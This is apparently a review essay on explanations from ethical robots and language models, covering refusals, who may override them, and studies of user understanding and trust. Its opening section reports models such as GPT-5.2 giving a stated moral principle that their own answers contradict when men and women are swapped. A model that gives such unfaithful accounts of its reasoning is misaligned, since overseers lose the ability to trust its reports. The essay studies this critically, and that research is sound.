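The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The explanations helped for every model, by between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones. A builder who wants a reason for a verdict should therefore ask the model that gave it rather than a more capable one.

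But the explanations didn't correct most of the errors, and some made the predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. The figure was around 7% for the leading models tested.

In one of these cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue. Its stated reason was that the numbers were equal and it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, which that principle would have ruled out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

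A moderator who read only the first explanation would think that the model avoided acting, and would have no reason to suspect that it treated men and women differently. But Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were systematically hiding social bias. In most of their data, misleading explanations were associated with features that mattered to the task, such as education when predicting income. They think models mainly struggle to express how they use such information.

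Other models made these predictions, so people might find the explanations more or less helpful. The researchers also collected only one answer to each question, although a model's answers can vary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that this randomness makes existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. If a model changes its verdict when a detail changes, the detail may be the cause, or the verdict might have changed anyway. Asking each question several times would help to show which.

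Whether a model explains its decision before or after making it also matters. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. In one version, the models had to reason before deciding, and in the other they decided first and then gave their reasons. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable.

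The models tended to appeal to duties and fairness when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences when they explained a decision they had already made. A moderator who saw only the later explanations could conclude that the robot was a utilitarian, although its reasoning beforehand would suggest the opposite. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking a model to explain itself may change how it decides, so neither account is necessarily false. Because the explanations differ with the order, a builder should fix whether the robot reasons before or after its verdict and tell the moderator which it does.

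Where a formal check is available, the language model only needs to put the calculated reason into words. A separate program can then compare the facts in the text with the facts in the calculation, and reject any explanation that adds or omits a fact. The comparison is easier if the language model has to mark each fact it mentions.

If a language model has to make the judgement itself, a builder can apply Mayne and colleagues' test to the robot's plans. Suppose the model rejects the lie to Frank, with the explanation that it exploits his affection for the robot. The builder could submit the same plan for a robot that arrived this morning and that Frank dislikes. If the explanation is the same, it isn't a reliable guide to how the model judges.

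## Deciding who has the last word

Suppose the moderator wants the robot to lie to Frank, and the robot answers that lying is bad in itself. The moderator now has a verdict and a reason, but neither determines what the robot does next. It could refuse, offer to beg instead, follow the order and record who gave it, or refer the matter to somebody else, such as Frank's daughter. Even a permissible suggestion may need somebody's agreement first, for example when a neighbour's child proposes a harmless change to Frank's day.

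Because the explanation is the same in all these cases, a builder can decide who has authority over the robot without changing the program that works out the reasons. In the 2022 system, the user has authority by default. Krarup and colleagues let the dialogue continue until users either understand the ethics of a plan or find one that meets their own moral standards.

### Choosing the principle that gives the wanted verdict

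In the trolley example, the conductor didn't like the answer under do-no-harm, so he switched to utilitarianism and pulled the lever. This works well as a way of exploring the rules, because he learned that the verdict depends on whether it matters more who causes a death or how many people die.

If switching principles also authorises the action, the rules can no longer stop him. Each of his options passes two of the three ethical tests, so a robot that requires only one pass would carry out either. It would also carry out Frank's heist, which passes under the principle he prefers. Adding principles could only increase the number of acceptable plans.

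Requiring a plan to pass all three tests would be too strict. Each option fails one of them, so the conductor would have no permissible option while the train is still coming. Somebody has to decide in advance which principle governs the robot's actions. Users can then look up the verdicts under the other principles without changing what the robot may do.

The shopping robot already has separate commands for the two purposes. A builder could let everyone use "suppose" and restrict "make it so" to people with the authority to change the rules.

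### When the user is right and when the rules should hold

The best reason to let users overrule the robot is that its rules and model contain mistakes. A moderator who has known Frank for years may notice at once that the model leaves out his distress, while its maintainer may take weeks to correct it. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that machines exist to carry out people's will and are sometimes wrong, and that it is irresponsible to always deny people the last word.

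Frank's case is the best argument against giving the user the last word. A rule against stealing is meant to prevent plans like his heist, and he is the person most likely to want an exception to it. The robot can't easily tell a user who has found a real mistake from one who finds a rule inconvenient, because both ask for the same thing.

Who can waive a rule may depend on whom it protects. The rule against lying protects Frank, so the moderator is in a poor position to waive it. Frank could waive it himself by telling the robot to use any trick that gets him out of the house. He can't waive the rule against theft, because somebody else would bear the loss.

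An example in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) fits this division. SocialBot, an agent that people talk to in Microsoft Teams, learns what its users like and which preferences it should share. Karli tells it, "You must share my likes about AI." That rule applies when Jan asks what Karli likes. Karli is setting a rule about Karli's own information, and Frank could have the same control over what his robot tells his family.

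### Trusted users and permanent rules

Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and making some moral norms impossible to remove. They propose both as future work, to stop malicious users from tampering with the shopping robot.

If only trusted users can remove norms, somebody has to decide whom to trust. If Frank's son buys the robot and lists only himself as a trusted user, Frank can't remove a norm that governs his daily life. The son may also be wrong about a norm, or have his own reasons for wanting it removed.

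Permanent norms protect against a bad decision by a trusted user, but they also preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote them. If the norm against leaving the shop with anything the robot hasn't bought were permanent, the robot could never bring home a free sample, or a watch the shop had repaired for Frank. The designer would have to think of such exceptions before making the norm permanent.

To keep users from overriding the norm against theft, the designer has to fix its rank as well as lock it against removal. New norms take priority over old ones in this system, so a user who can't remove the norm could otherwise add one that outranks it.

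### Five tests for a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, treat authority as one of several conditions that a command must meet. Before a robot accepts a command to do something, it should be able to answer five questions:

1. **Knowledge:** Do I know how to do it?
2. **Capacity:** Am I physically able to do it?
3. **Priority and timing:** Can I do it right now?
4. **Social role:** Does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
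5. **Permissibility:** Would it violate a moral or social norm?

The last two conditions form a rule in the robot's program:

```
obl(robot, X) ∧ ¬per(robot, ¬X)  ⇒  goal(robot, X)
```

The robot adopts X as a goal if it has an obligation to do X and no permission to leave X undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can give ordinary commands, but only an administrator can give certain others. The permission comes from the safety rule, which allows any agent to leave an action undone if the action might harm somebody.

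In this scheme, an administrator can oblige the robot to do more things than a supervisor can, but under the safety rule the robot may still decline an unsafe command from either. A person can change its answer only by changing the facts that make the command unsafe.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near the edge of a surface. A person tells it to walk forward, and it answers that there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the command, the robot objects that it is unsafe. The person then says, "I will catch you." The robot accepts this as an exception to its belief that walking forward might harm it, and walks when told again.

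This is a good way to settle a disagreement, because the person has answered the robot's reason and the safety rule still applies. But the robot accepted the person's claim without checking it. If Frank's robot did the same, a moderator could get it to lie by claiming that Frank had agreed, so it should accept that claim only from Frank.

The order of the tests also affects what people learn from a refusal. The program first checks whether the robot knows how to do something. If the robot doesn't, the program gives that as the reason and never runs the moral test. If Frank asked such a robot to pick a lock for the heist, it would answer that it doesn't know how, and he might offer to teach it.

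People seem to dislike refusals of this kind. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed 97 Americans videos in which somebody tells a Nao to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or full of water or hot coffee, and the robot would have difficulty with all three actions. Each participant saw three such requests and chose the best of four refusals for each one:

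| Reason the robot gives | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |

Nearly nine out of ten choices therefore included the moral reason. The pattern held regardless of how wrong or difficult the action was. Participants were split on whether to mention the difficulty as well. Some thought it weakened the moral point, while others hoped it would discourage people from asking again. But the participants didn't need that information themselves, because the researchers had already told them what the robot could do.

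A robot that follows this preference has to run the moral test even when it already knows it can't carry out the command. In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) likewise want a robot to check whether the person has authority and whether it can and should obey, and to give its reasons if it refuses.

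### Which refusals a user can override

Slavkovik and colleagues go a step further and ask which refusals a person should be able to override. Their paper is a position paper, with a proposal but no working system. The proposed answer depends on why the machine refuses:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No | There is no food in the house for a sandwich |
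| It is unsafe for the user | Yes | A surgeon wants to use a risky approach |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings | No | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | A passenger wants a robot taxi to drive off-road |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot is due to clean the floor later |

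To override a refusal, the user has to show that they have the authority and agree to take on liability. If the refusal is based on a norm, they must also discuss it with the machine first and understand that they are about to violate it. The machine should explain which norm applies and why it exists. Slavkovik and colleagues leave open how the discussion should end, which matters if neither side gives way.

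The paper isn't consistent about danger to the user. Its table lets users override refusals that protect them. But in one example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross the road while a driver is running a red light, and Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that the person should have no choice. The two positions are compatible if users can override a refusal only when they know the risk, as the surgeon does, because the blind person hasn't seen the car.

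The line between unsafe and unethical is harder to defend. Users can't override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers haven't agreed to the risk. But they can override a moral refusal, and one of the paper's examples is an assistant that won't send phishing emails. The recipients haven't agreed to the risk either. Frank's heist raises the same problem, because whether he can override the robot would depend on how it words its refusal. He can override it by accepting liability if the stated reason is that burglary is illegal, but not if the reason is that a guard could get hurt.

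A better test for an override is who would suffer the harm. Frank could then accept risks to himself that he understands, but neither he nor the moderator could accept risks on the guard's behalf. Some cases would still be difficult, such as Slavkovik and colleagues' example of a robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The owner would suffer most of the harm, but the robot may have this rule because he asked for help when he was sober.

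Liability is also a weak safeguard by itself, because it determines who pays afterwards, and somebody who expects to get away with a theft won't mind accepting it. A record of each override is a better safeguard, provided somebody reads it. It should include who gave the order, which rule it broke, what reason the robot gave, and whether the exception was for one occasion only. A rule probably needs changing if five carers have overridden it for similar reasons, but it is probably fine if only Frank overrides it, and always on the way to a jeweller's.

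### How people react to a refusal

Builders might worry that a robot that refuses will lose its users' trust. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, collected ratings for their Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation for testing when and how robots should refuse. They had 54 people read ten short scenarios. In one of them, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, participants saw one of three responses and rated it on a scale from 1 to 7:

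| Response | Average trust |
|---|---|
| The robot complies | 2.84 |
| It refuses and expresses concern that somebody could get hurt | 6.11 |
| It refuses and proposes something safer, such as using a dolly | 6.20 |

The difference between obeying and refusing is very large, but all ten commands were plainly risky. The scores therefore show that people distrust a robot that does something obviously dangerous, but not how they react when they think the robot is wrong to refuse. The participants were also reading about other people's commands. Their average age was 22 and most lived in Ukraine, so Kuzmenko and Shvai treat the results as provisional.

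The two refusals differed by only 0.09 on trust, which is too little to prefer either. But participants rated the one that offered an alternative as safer and the one that expressed concern as more empathic. Nobody rated a plain "no", so the study can't show how much the concern or the alternative added.

The simulation itself provides some support for alternatives. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed a trained robot's options to ask for clarification or propose something else, the share of risky commands it carried out with harmful results rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. But the simulated person is a set of formulas, and the researchers had to assume how people would respond to those two options.

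In another paper, *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a robot refuses the participants themselves. Thirty-eight people played a computer game in which they fought fires with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire for 30 seconds. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at several points during the game.

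| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust dropped by more than three points in both groups, so the explanation did little to reduce the immediate loss. But by the end of the game, trust had almost fully recovered among the players who got an explanation, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

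A longer questionnaire before and after the game gave a less clear result. Trust fell by 6.35 points in the first group and 5.79 in the second. Only the first drop was statistically significant. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence for the explanation, but the two drops are nearly the same size.

The robot in the game also had an excellent excuse and came back to help half a minute later. If Frank's robot refuses to lie, it will keep refusing, so a moderator who disagrees with the rule may not regain trust in the same way, however well the robot explains itself.

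The content of the reason matters too. Hanson and colleagues cite Malle and Phillips's 2023 study of robots in moral dilemmas, in which justifications based on norms preserved trust and reduced blame, while correct explanations of the causes did not. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how robots should say 'no'*, argue that the phrasing of a refusal also matters.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested this with 58 people, who watched videos of two students playing Battleship with the humanoid robot Pepper. While one student is out of the room, the other asks Pepper for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper either asks whether the student should be requesting that or rebukes the student, saying that this is wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

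Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and only this combination clearly made them like the robot less. For the wallet, the gentle question seemed too polite, and there was weak evidence that people found it not harsh enough, but it didn't make them like the robot less. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of the gentler refusal.

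Of the suggestions in these studies, the hint comes closest to one that reasonable people might defend. Participants saw it as a fairly minor offence, and many moderators might see a white lie that gets Frank to exercise the same way. A robot that lectured moderators about honesty would probably annoy them. It could instead ask whether Frank would mind finding out about the lie, which would also invite the moderator to supply a fact that might change the verdict.

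### One suggestion in different circumstances

Suppose Frank's robot sends his daughter a report every Sunday, and this week's draft lists the walks he missed. Frank suggests leaving them out. The household has agreed that deontology governs the robot's actions and that deceiving someone is a bad action. Frank controls information about himself, and nobody can accept a risk on behalf of other people.

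| Circumstances | Verdict | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter only wants to know whether Frank is well, and he is | Permissible | Leaves the walks out |
| The report lists his walks, and without the missed ones she would think he had gone out every day | Impermissible: it would deceive her | Refuses, explains why, and offers to replace the list with a note that Frank would rather not report on his walks |
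| Frank asks again under utilitarianism, which permits the shortened list | Permissible, but only under that principle | Shows him the verdict and still refuses |
| Frank accepts the note, but he made a rule last spring that the report must cover his walks | Impermissible under his own rule | Reminds him of the rule, lets him suspend it for this week, and records the exception |
| Frank accepts the note, but his doctor has a rule that the daughter must hear about missed walks, which could be a sign of heart trouble | Impermissible: it puts Frank at risk | Explains the risk and offers to call the doctor; if Frank understands and still insists, sends the note and records the override |
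| He missed a walk because he had left a pan on the stove and it caught fire, and a family lives upstairs | Impermissible: it puts others at risk | Reports the fire, even if Frank objects |
| The moderator, not Frank, makes the suggestion, to save the daughter from worrying | Not yet settled: the information is Frank's | Asks Frank before changing anything |
| The planner runs out of time | Unknown | Tells Frank so, holds the report back, and asks the moderator to decide |

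Frank is most likely to argue about the note. His daughter will see that he is keeping something from her, and she may worry more than she would about two missed walks. The robot should show him the exact wording before it sends anything, so he can choose the full report instead or ring her first.

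## Testing whether users come to understand the robot's values

After a long argument with Frank's robot, the moderator may say that they now understand how it judges plans. Researchers can accept this claim, or test it by describing a new plan and asking the moderator to predict the robot's verdict. Studies of explainable planning have mostly relied on such claims, but Krarup and colleagues asked for predictions in their 2022 study.

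### Why predictions are a better test

People's ratings of their own understanding may not measure how well they actually understand. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, had 100 people rate how well they understood different explanations of a robot's route across a map. One explanation listed every move. Another listed only the moves where the choice mattered and said that all other decisions led to equivalent routes. People rated the full list higher, although the shorter version left out only moves where the choice made no difference. The extra text may have made them feel better informed without helping them predict what the robot would do on another map.

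Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, collected both ratings and predictions. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They taught people about a program that predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. Without help, participants first guessed the program's output for a set of people. One group then read reports containing all the available explanations. The other group picked questions from a list, such as what would have to change to reverse the prediction, and read the answers one at a time. Finally, everybody predicted the output for the original set again.

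The two groups started at about the same level, but the people who chose their own questions did better at the end (p = .004). The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen person from this group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other about 65% of the time. The people who chose their questions didn't rate their own understanding any higher than the other group did, so a study that relied on ratings would have missed the benefit.

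The way Mindlin and colleagues excluded participants weakens the result. They recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded some people for justifying their final predictions with "Work Life Balance", an irrelevant attribute included as an attention check. But somebody who thinks an irrelevant attribute matters has also misunderstood the program, so the check may have removed some of the people for whom the explanations had not worked.

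Correct predictions show what Mindlin and colleagues call functional understanding, which is enough to use a system but may not include knowing how it works inside. A moderator who wants to know which suggestions the robot will accept mostly needs this kind of understanding. Predictions also measure understanding separately from agreement, because a moderator who thinks the robot's principle is wrong can still get every prediction right.

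### From the trolley to the footbridge

For the 2022 study, Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and paid them £1.50 for about ten minutes. They excluded anyone who took less than three minutes or more than 30, which left 245. The average age was 27, and about two-thirds were men.

Participants first read the trolley problem, with a man at the lever. They then read that a robot judges such cases by a moral principle in its operating system, and they read its judgement of this case. The text gave a reason for the judgement but didn't name the principle. Each participant read one of six versions, which covered three principles, each with and without a contrast.

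| Principle | Both versions: pulling the lever is... | Contrastive version only: refraining is... |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible, because pulling a lever isn't inherently bad | also permissible, because doing nothing isn't inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | permissible, because saving five lives is better than saving one | impermissible, because saving one life is worse than saving five |
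| Do-no-harm | impermissible, because the man's action causes the one death | permissible, because his action doesn't cause the five deaths |

Participants ticked a box to confirm that they had read and understood the judgement, then read the footbridge problem, where the choice is whether to push a man. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, or that neither is. They used a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Participants were told to set aside their own moral views.

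The predictions depended strongly on which principle the explanation used (F(6,944) = 33.45, p < .0001). Readers of the deontological and do-no-harm explanations thought the robot was less likely to approve of pushing, and more likely to approve of refraining, than readers of the utilitarian explanation did. These differences were statistically significant both with and without a contrast.

The differences between the groups' ratings were also large. The paper labels the statistics for individual comparisons as *F* values, but some are negative, which an *F* value can't be, and the p-values fit *t* values instead. If they are *t* values, the groups' ratings for pushing differed by about 1.3 to 1.7 standard deviations.

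The contrastive explanations didn't do significantly better than the others. Krarup and colleagues single out two comparisons that came close:

- **Do-no-harm (p = .065).** People who had read the contrastive version thought the robot more likely to approve of refraining. This is correct, since refraining doesn't cause the five deaths.
- **Deontology (p = .07).** People who had read the contrastive version thought the robot more likely to say that neither option is ethical. This is wrong. Refraining isn't inherently bad, as the contrastive version had just told them about the trolley case.

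The paper presents both results as signs that contrastive explanations have more influence, but in the deontology group the influence was in the wrong direction. The two p-values also don't seem to be corrected for the number of comparisons, which was 12 (three principles times four verdicts). Across that many comparisons, chance alone would produce, on average, about one p-value of .07 or lower.

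The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, though. The two differences that narrowly missed statistical significance were about 0.4 standard deviations each. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 100 people per group, and these groups had about 40.

Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out the contrast for themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information. The story had told everybody that the man had two options, so they already knew the alternative. Even if the contrastive versions had clearly done better, the result would have been hard to interpret, because those versions also gave people a second verdict and a second reason, and the benefit might have come from this additional information.

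### Getting the right answer without understanding

Krarup and colleagues conclude that participants must have transferred their understanding of the robot's reasoning from one dilemma to the other. Part of their argument is convincing. Participants who read the deontology text and those who read the utilitarianism text both learned that pulling the lever was permissible, but the two groups made different predictions about pushing. The verdict on pulling can't explain that difference, so the rest of the text must have affected their predictions.

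The do-no-harm group's answers are weaker evidence of understanding. These participants had read that it was impermissible to kill one person to save five, so they could have answered correctly about the footbridge by simply repeating that verdict. Participants who had read about utilitarianism could also have answered correctly by repeating the opposite verdict.

Only the deontology group had to predict a change, from "pulling is permissible" to "pushing is impermissible". To do so, they needed to know that pushing a man off a bridge is bad in itself, which was not in the explanation. That prediction would be wrong for a robot whose modeller had left the value of pushing at zero.

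Participants presumably filled the gap with their own moral views, and most people think it is wrong to push the man. Krarup and colleagues argue that the differences between groups rule out this reliance on personal views. The differences do show that the groups can't all have relied only on their own views. But deontology readers may have relied on theirs because their text gave them little guidance, while utilitarianism readers had a rule they could apply directly.

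A comparison group that read no explanation would have helped to settle this. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) includes such a group. Participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, either with or without a reason, and the advice influenced both groups. They gave their own moral judgements instead of predicting a robot's, but the same comparison would work for predictions. If people who read only the robot's verdict on the trolley case predicted its footbridge verdict as well as people who also read the reason, the reason would have taught the second group nothing.

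The footbridge also can't show whether people can tell deontology from do-no-harm. Both principles permit refraining and forbid pushing, so someone who mistook one robot for the other would still make the right prediction. The paper reports how the deontology and do-no-harm groups each differed from the utilitarianism group, but not how they differed from each other. The researchers probably did compare them, because the reported p-values are three times what the *t* values alone would give, which is the standard correction for comparing all three pairs of principles.

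The six groups in the paper add up to 242 people, not 245. The 944 in the main result also fits a total of 242, because four ratings from each of 242 people make 968, and subtracting the 24 combinations of principle, explanation type and verdict leaves 944. This means the analysis treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people. But those ratings are linked, since someone who expects the robot to approve of pushing will usually not expect it to say that neither option is ethical. An effect as large as the main one would almost certainly remain if the analysis accounted for this, but the mistake is another reason to give the borderline results little weight.

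Most importantly, each participant only read one fixed text about one dilemma with two possible actions, without proposing any changes. The study provides some evidence that a short explanation can affect what people expect of a robot, but it didn't test whether they learn more by suggesting changes and seeing which are accepted.

### Studies in which people questioned ordinary plans

Some studies of plans with no moral content did let people make suggestions. In 2021, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, most of them in technical jobs, to imagine working in the warehouse with the robots Tom and Jerry. The volunteers questioned the plan for as long as they found it useful. The ten who saw each new plan next to the original, with the differences and costs highlighted, asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 for the ten who saw the same plans without the highlighting.

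Volunteers then filled in a questionnaire about how satisfied they were with the explanations, which measures how well people *feel* they understand. The median answer was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value is about .0000001, but the same *t* value from 20 independent people would give about .00003. The test seems to have treated each answer as if it came from a different person.

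Both groups could make suggestions, so the study compared two ways of displaying the answers. The researchers say they didn't try to track how the volunteers' ideas about the system changed. Some volunteers wanted more than a comparison of plans. One expected a good explanation to offer "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) measured how well people planned. Six planning researchers from one research group had to organise parcel deliveries with two trucks and very little fuel. In each round, they chose which goals the plan had to achieve, and the planner tried to find a plan that achieved them. Three of the researchers could also ask why a plan didn't achieve a particular goal, and the system answered with the other goals that clashed with it.

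All three participants who could ask questions reached a score of 9, out of a possible 14, in an average of 6.3 rounds. Of the three who couldn't, two used all ten rounds and averaged 8.5, and one gave up after five. The score is a more objective measure than a questionnaire, and it makes sense that people choose goals better once they know which ones clash. But people can also find a good plan by trial and error, and six specialists who already knew the method are too few to show much. Fouilhé and colleagues later scored plans in a similar way with 131 people, but neither study tested predictions.

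Chen and colleagues asked participants to rate seven kinds of explanation for each of three routes, but didn't let them make suggestions. Participants gave higher ratings to explanations that included a reason, such as "because it leads to the shortest route", than to a bare statement that the robot moved east. One of the seven options was no explanation, and it got low ratings. But participants were asked how well they understood the information in the explanation, which is hard to answer when there isn't one. The analysis also treated all 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them.

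A more recent study, Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), analysed answers from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. (BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions.) Participants read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Those with contrastive explanations rated their understanding higher than those with full explanations in only one of the six scenarios (p = .04). With six tests, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is about one in four. Winikoff didn't ask the group without explanations about understanding, so the study can't show whether either kind of explanation improved it.

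One of Winikoff's scenarios suggests a reason to let users choose the contrast case. The contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it, and left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation. Winikoff thinks they may not have considered throwing the pancake a likely alternative. Users who asked the question themselves could name the alternative they had in mind.

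| Study | People analysed | Could they make suggestions? | How the researchers measured understanding or its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krarup and colleagues, 2021 | 20 | Yes, about the actions in the plan | Satisfaction with the explanations |
| Eifler and Hoffmann | 6 | Yes, about the goals | Score of the plan, number of rounds and rated helpfulness |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | No | Rated understanding and time spent |
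| Krarup and colleagues, 2022 | 242 or 245 | No | Predictions of a new moral verdict |
| Winikoff | 104 | No | Rated understanding |

Searches of the preprint literature from 2023 to 2026 found no replication of the trolley and footbridge study, and no study in which people proposed changes to an ethical robot's plan and then predicted its verdicts. Two studies come close. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had 800 people read an AI model's step-by-step moral reasoning about a picture and say whether it contained an error. This goes beyond asking people whether they understand, but the participants only read a fixed text. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) let some participants discuss an explanation with a chatbot and tested understanding by having people choose between AI models, but the explanations were not about ethics.

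### A test that tells the principles apart

A better test needs cases in which each principle gives a different answer. It also has to tell people which actions and facts the robot considers good or bad, so that they don't have to guess. Here is a constructed example with Frank:

> Frank needs some exercise this afternoon, and the robot has time for only one plan. In Plan A, the robot tells Frank that his neighbour has asked him to come for a walk. This is a lie, but the neighbour is glad to see him and they walk together. Frank never finds out. In Plan B, the robot suggests a walk, and Frank goes alone. In the robot's model, lying is bad in itself and suggesting a walk is neutral. Exercise is worth +5 and company +3. Neither plan has any bad effects, and no other plan would do more good than Plan A. Which plans will the robot permit: only A, only B, both or neither?

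A deontological robot permits only Plan B, because Plan A contains a lie. A utilitarian robot permits only Plan A, because its outcome is worth 8 and Plan B's is worth 5. A do-no-harm robot permits both, because neither plan causes anything bad.

With a single question, people have a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. Researchers can therefore change one fact at a time and ask again:

| Change to the story | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Do-no-harm |
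|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Only B | Only A | Both |
| The neighbour really did ask, so the robot isn't lying | Both | Only A | Both |
| The neighbour is out, so Frank walks alone in both plans | Only B | Both | Both |
| Frank finds out about the lie and is upset (−2) | Only B | Only A | Only B |

Each change affects the verdict under only one principle. For example, someone who understands the utilitarian robot should change their prediction when the neighbour is out, but not when Frank gets upset, because Plan A is still worth 6. The full test should also include cases where the answer is "neither", such as when a deontological robot is offered two plans that both involve lying.

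People who disapprove of lying would get all four deontology answers right without learning anything about the robot. To detect this, researchers could ask participants for their own verdicts before showing them any explanations. They could also replace the lie with something few people mind, such as switching off the television, and tell participants that the robot's model marks it as bad in itself. People who answered from their own conscience would then answer incorrectly.

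Before the test, participants would learn about the robot from other cases. Researchers could divide them into groups that receive:

- only the robot's verdicts
- the verdicts and the reasons for them
- the verdicts, the reasons and contrast cases that the researchers chose
- the robot's answers to suggestions that they make themselves
- a transcript of another participant's suggestions and the robot's answers

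The last two groups would see the same information. If the people who made suggestions predicted the robot's verdicts better than those who read the transcripts, making suggestions must have helped. Mindlin and colleagues' study couldn't show this, because the people who asked questions saw only the answers they had chosen, while the others got everything at once.

With about 100 people in each group, the study could reliably detect differences as large as the two that narrowly missed statistical significance in 2022. The researchers should give each participant a single score before comparing the groups, so that they don't count anyone more than once. They could ask participants what the robot's verdict was instead of having them tick a box marked "read and understood". *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* asked participants a similar question about the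 advice they had read.

Researchers could also test participants by showing them a plan that the robot rejects and asking them to change it so that the robot will accept it and Frank still gets his exercise and company. With the deontological robot, a participant might suggest that it ring the neighbour first and ask whether he would like to go for a walk. If he says yes, the robot can invite Frank without lying. The program that checks plans could mark these answers automatically, and participants would be much less likely to guess an acceptable change than to guess the right verdict out of four.

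## Testing whether users' trust fits the robot's reliability

A moderator who can predict what Frank's robot will permit still has to decide when to rely on it. The 2022 study by Krarup and colleagues measured only predictions, so it can't show whether people would rely on the robot when they should.

### More trust isn't always better

Suppose the robot gives 20 verdicts on plans for Frank's week, and 14 of them are right. Four moderators each go through all 20 and accept or reject them:

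| Moderator | Right verdicts accepted (of 14) | Wrong verdicts rejected (of 6) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Accepts 14 verdicts at random | about 10 | about 2 | about 12 |
| Checks each verdict | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The moderator who accepts every verdict trusts the robot most and would probably rate it highest in a questionnaire. The one who checks each verdict accepts only 13 but makes three more correct decisions. Only this moderator's trust is calibrated, or close to it.

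The overall level of trust isn't enough to show whether users' trust fits the robot's reliability. The moderator who accepts 14 verdicts at random accepts 70% of them, which matches how often the robot is right, but would have done better to accept them all.

The number of correct decisions also depends on how often the robot is wrong. If it were right 19 times out of 20, someone who accepted everything would make 19 correct decisions without looking at any of the plans. A fairer measure is the share of the robot's right verdicts that a person accepts minus the share of its wrong verdicts that they accept. This is zero for the first three moderators, however reliable the robot is, and 12/14 − 1/6, or 69 percentage points, for the last one.

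Neither score reflects how serious a mistake is. A moderator who wrongly accepts a plan to lock Frank out could put him in hospital, whereas wrongly rejecting a harmless walk makes him miss an afternoon's exercise. Researchers should therefore report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

### Trust in ability and moral trust

A moderator can also trust the robot's calculations but not its values. Researchers call trust in the calculations *capacity trust* or *performance trust*, and trust in the values *moral trust*.

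Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed a game to separate these two kinds of violation. A person and a robot search an area for targets. The team gains 100 points for each gold target and loses 100 for each red one. The team also loses 100 for each pink target, but the robot gets those points for itself. A robot that picks red targets is incompetent, and one that picks pink targets is selfish, but the team loses the same amount either way. After each round, the person has to accept or discard the robot's score before seeing it. Their choices show how far they rely on the robot, without asking how they feel about it.

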